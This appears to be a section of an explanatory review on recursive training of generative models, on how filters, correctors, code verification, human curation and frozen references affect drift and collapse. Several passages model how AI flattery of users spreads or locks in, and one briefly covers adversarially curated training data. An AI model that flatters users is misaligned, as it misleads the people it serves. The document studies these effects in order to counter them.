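Yi and colleagues also trained a generator of handwritten digits on 500 real images and then on its own filtered output. A verifier network judged how real each image looked, and they kept the top 10% for each digit. After 40 rounds, the generator's error score reached 21.2, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained on 60,000 real images. But the best verifier had trained on those same 60,000 images, which means much of the improvement came indirectly from human data. With verifiers that had seen fewer real images, progress stopped earlier or reversed.

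The theory covers a simple regression model with one correct set of parameters, and the paper questions whether natural language has a single true model. Even so, the result explains why a judge that shares the members' bias offers no protection. If θ_c already lies where the members agree, the filter keeps them there and pulls them back if they drift towards the truth.

### Correcting an output instead of rejecting it

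A program that contains independent information can correct an output that every member got wrong. Gillman, Freeman and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training*, tried this with a model that generates human movements from written descriptions. Its figures sometimes floated or put a leg through the floor. The researchers used a physics simulator to replace each movement with the closest one it could physically reproduce, and trained the model on the corrected movements and the original human recordings.

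Over 50 rounds, the model with correction produced more realistic movements than one trained on its raw output. In the hardest test, with only 64 human recordings and an equal number of generated ones, only the uncorrected model collapsed.

Their theory describes an ideal corrector of strength γ, which replaces the model's output distribution p with (p + γp*)/(1 + γ), where p* is the best distribution the model could learn. In the toy loop, this amounts to replacing a fraction γ/(1 + γ) of the generated targets with the truth, or half of them when γ = 1. They proved that errors shrink faster when γ is larger, provided the model starts close to p* and every round includes human data.

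A simulator is an ideal corrector only for what it models. It can detect a leg passing through a floor, but it has no information about what the person who wrote the description wanted. Gillman and colleagues did find fewer movements unrelated to the description after correction, probably because the generator degraded less overall.

### Votes checked by running code

For mathematics, developers can have a computer carry out the calculation. Liao and colleagues added this step to majority-vote training:

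1. The model samples 64 answers to a problem, each with its reasoning.
2. A second language model, the verifier, turns each line of reasoning into a short program.
3. A computer runs the program, and the answer counts as verified if it matches the result.
4. Verified answers get five votes and the others get one.
5. The answer with the most votes becomes the pseudo-label.

If seven of ten samples give a wrong answer and three give the right one, the wrong answer wins an ordinary vote. If each sample that passes the check counts as five votes, and two of the three right samples pass but none of the wrong ones do, the right answer wins by 11 votes to 7.

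The method beat plain majority-vote training in all 15 combinations of model and test. The largest gain was on AIME 2024, where a 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 15.8% to 20.8%. When the verifier read the reasoning without running code, the score was 18.3%, so about half of the gain came from running the code. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a gain of five percentage points equals 1.5 problems, and the consistency across tests is better evidence than the size of this gain.

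The difference was much larger on the logic puzzles about liars and truth-tellers, where plain voting had made the model worse. When the verifier translated the solutions into logical formulas and a program checked them, accuracy rose from 52.1% to 78.5%.

The computer's arithmetic is reliable, but translating the problem into code is error-prone. In the AIME experiment, the verifier's judgements were right only 73% of the time. Liao and colleagues therefore gave verified answers extra votes, which worked better than discarding all the others. With a very weak verifier, the labels became less stable than under plain voting. A program can also run correctly on a misreading of the problem and confirm the wrong answer.

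Even with the extra votes, only answers the model sampled can win. If all 64 samples are wrong, the code may compute the right result, but this method never uses it as a label. A developer could change the method to use the code's result, at the risk of training on the verifier's mistakes.

### When people choose among the outputs

Users of image generators often see several versions of a picture and keep one, and the ones they keep can end up in later training data. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, studied what happens when a model trains on such choices repeatedly. Let r(x) measure how much people like output x. If they choose from a very large number of candidates, each round multiplies the probability of x by e^r(x) and then rescales. After t rounds,

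pₜ(x) ∝ p₀(x)e^(t·r(x)).

The most popular outputs gradually replace the rest. An output with p₀(x) = 0 never appears, however much people would have liked it. People's choices can therefore promote a better value that some member occasionally expresses, but they can't introduce one that no member expresses.

A selection rule can also favour things nobody intended. In one experiment, Ferbach and colleagues kept generated pictures that a classifier could label confidently, whatever they showed. Some kinds of object were easier to label, and over successive rounds they crowded out the others. When two thirds of the training data were real photographs, the proportions of each kind stayed roughly even.

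How much human data it takes depends on how strongly users favour the trait. Suppose users choose between two answers and always take the more flattering one. If the model flatters with probability p, the chosen answer flatters with probability 2p − p². If people write a share a of the targets and never flatter, then

p′ = (1 − a)(2p − p²).

Flattery disappears only if a, the share of targets that people write, is at least one half. If people write 20% of the targets, flattery settles at 75% of answers. The threshold for voting is only one ninth because a vote makes rare answers rarer, while a user who always prefers the flattering one of two candidates nearly doubles the frequency of flattery when it is rare. With four candidates, people would have to write three quarters of the targets to eliminate flattery.

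Some of those who select the training data may be hostile. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, to test loops in which attackers deliberately made bad selections. Adding real photographs brought the output closer to the real distribution, but a limited amount was not enough to defend against the attack.

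### What a frozen reference can and can't do

Developers can also mix in output from a frozen copy of the original model. The theory of Ferbach and colleagues gives this the same guarantee of stability as mixing in human data. If two thirds of the targets come from the frozen model and one third from users' choices between pairs, an error that the frozen model makes 30% of the time will stay between 20% and 60% in the loop. The lower limit holds because the frozen model contributes 20% by itself, and the upper limit holds because choosing between two candidates at most doubles an output's frequency.

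Mixing in a frozen model's output, like restarting from a clean base, protects against errors that develop later but not against those already present.

### When preferences follow the models

All the calculations about users assumed that their preferences stay the same. Wei and colleagues let them move. In each round, people's preferences w shift slightly towards the average features of what the model now produces:

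w′ = (1 − β)w + β × (average output),

where β is the speed of adaptation. If the model trains only on pictures that users chose, almost any kind of output can take over, provided that it starts with a large enough lead in both the model's output and people's preferences. They call this winner lock-in. In an unfiltered loop of this kind, people's approval at the end is weak evidence that the outcome is good, because the loop helped produce the approval.

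With enough reference data, every starting point provably leads to the same end state. In the accompanying experiments, a simulated user who initially preferred aeroplanes ended up with a generator that drew aeroplanes more than 95% of the time, and one who preferred cats got mostly cats. When 90% of the training images were real photographs, all ten categories stayed about equally common for both users.

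These experiments show little about drift itself. The simulated users wanted only aeroplanes or only cats from the start, and with β at 0.01 they could move less than a fifth of the way to a new preference in 20 rounds. The proof's conditions are also much stricter than the experiment's. At the experiment's strength of preference, the proof guarantees a single end state only if fewer than about one in ten billion training images is generated. The researchers note that their constants describe the worst case.

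*The Lock-in Hypothesis* explains how a group can lock in a false belief even while its members keep receiving new evidence. In its model, people treat an AI system's answers as independent evidence, although these partly repeat what they told the system themselves. They count the same evidence again in every round. With N − 1 users, a system that gives their stated beliefs a weight of λ₁, and users who give the system's a weight of λ₂, false beliefs become permanent if

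(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1.

With 100 users, the loop crosses the threshold if each side gives the other's stated confidence slightly more than a tenth of its face value. Above the threshold, repetition makes the group's confidence grow exponentially while real observations arrive at a constant rate, so early mistakes soon outweigh the observations. An anchor that supplies true observations at a fixed rate may therefore be too weak to correct a loop that counts its own output as evidence.

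The evidence from behaviour is less clear. One simulation used 100 instances of a small language model as artificial people. Their opinions on a political question began in two camps and were almost uniform after 200 rounds. In records of real conversations with ChatGPT, the variety of ideas in users' messages dropped suddenly and stayed lower after some new versions came out, but in other cases it increased. The researchers take the drops as a sign of the feedback loop, but a new version may also attract different users or encourage different tasks.

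### Anchors for values

Programs can check some safety behaviour, but not whether advice was too flattering. The cheapest substitute is a model judge. Based on Yi and colleagues' result, though, a judge as biased toward flattery as the ensemble's members would keep them at their present level of flattery. Panels of judges help less than their size suggests because the judges' errors overlap.

A judge from another model family can still be useful for qualities that models don't all get wrong. Guo and colleagues repeated the evaluation behind their task-based filter with Flan-T5-XL, which is from a different family from the models in the chain, and found that the filter's benefit did not depend on the original evaluator. But that filter rewarded clear communication and had let through regularised verbs such as "wringed", and a different judge doesn't help if the criterion doesn't cover the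 error.

New human judgement is the most direct anchor for values. The theory of curated data supports using it, since repeated selection moves models towards what the choosers prefer. But it could take a lot of work. If a voting loop of five members trained on 10,000 conversations that invite flattery, people would have to write more than 1,600 of the answers in every round to break a consensus to flatter.

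The choice of raters also matters. Ferbach and colleagues cite a collection of generated images whose human raters were mostly from Western, educated and rich societies. Raters who use the models every day may have adopted some of the models' preferences. Developers could recruit people who rarely use the models, or keep judgements collected before the loop began. Those older judgements can't drift, but a loop anchored to them would entrench the values people held at the time, even if people later changed their minds for good reasons.

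Written principles avoid some of these problems because they don't change with users' tastes and can be applied to millions of answers with little effort. In the experiments by Ren and colleagues, telling the ranking model to prefer concise answers slowed the growth of long ones. But the researchers had already noticed that trait and could describe it in a few words. A principle such as "be kind but honest" needs interpretation, and if a model inside the loop interprets it, a model that tends to flatter may treat flattery as kindness. DeepSeek partly addresses this by combining written criteria with human annotations, which show how people apply the criteria to particular cases.

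Audits by independent groups can find what developers overlook or have reason to ignore. They should test for specific harms because, as Proskurina and colleagues found, a bias can grow before general test scores fall. Auditors are most useful when their errors differ from the developers', which is less likely if both use the same models to score answers. Audits can also only select among existing versions of a model. If every version flatters users, auditors can reject them all but can't produce one that doesn't. And if developers keep choosing versions by the same audit, they will increasingly select models that pass it, whether or not those models still have the underlying trait.

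Of these measures, tests for known traits need the fewest resources and are the easiest to repeat. Developers must repeat them during training, because a single test at the start would have missed the misalignment that Abdel Sadek and colleagues observed. But somebody must think of the trait beforehand, since methods that search for unnamed traits miss those the base model already had. Many tests also use a language model to score the answers.

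A test can also show where human effort should go. If it identifies the kinds of conversation in which members flatter, developers can ask people to write answers for those conversations and raise the share of true targets there, even if human data remain scarce overall. Choosing photographs of the threatened categories worked this way for the image generator. Values may be harder to cover, because flattery can appear in almost any conversation and a few thousand corrected examples may not generalise to the rest. Xie and Hu list the persistence of traits over repeated distillation as an open question, and part of it is how many human answers it would take to remove a trait.
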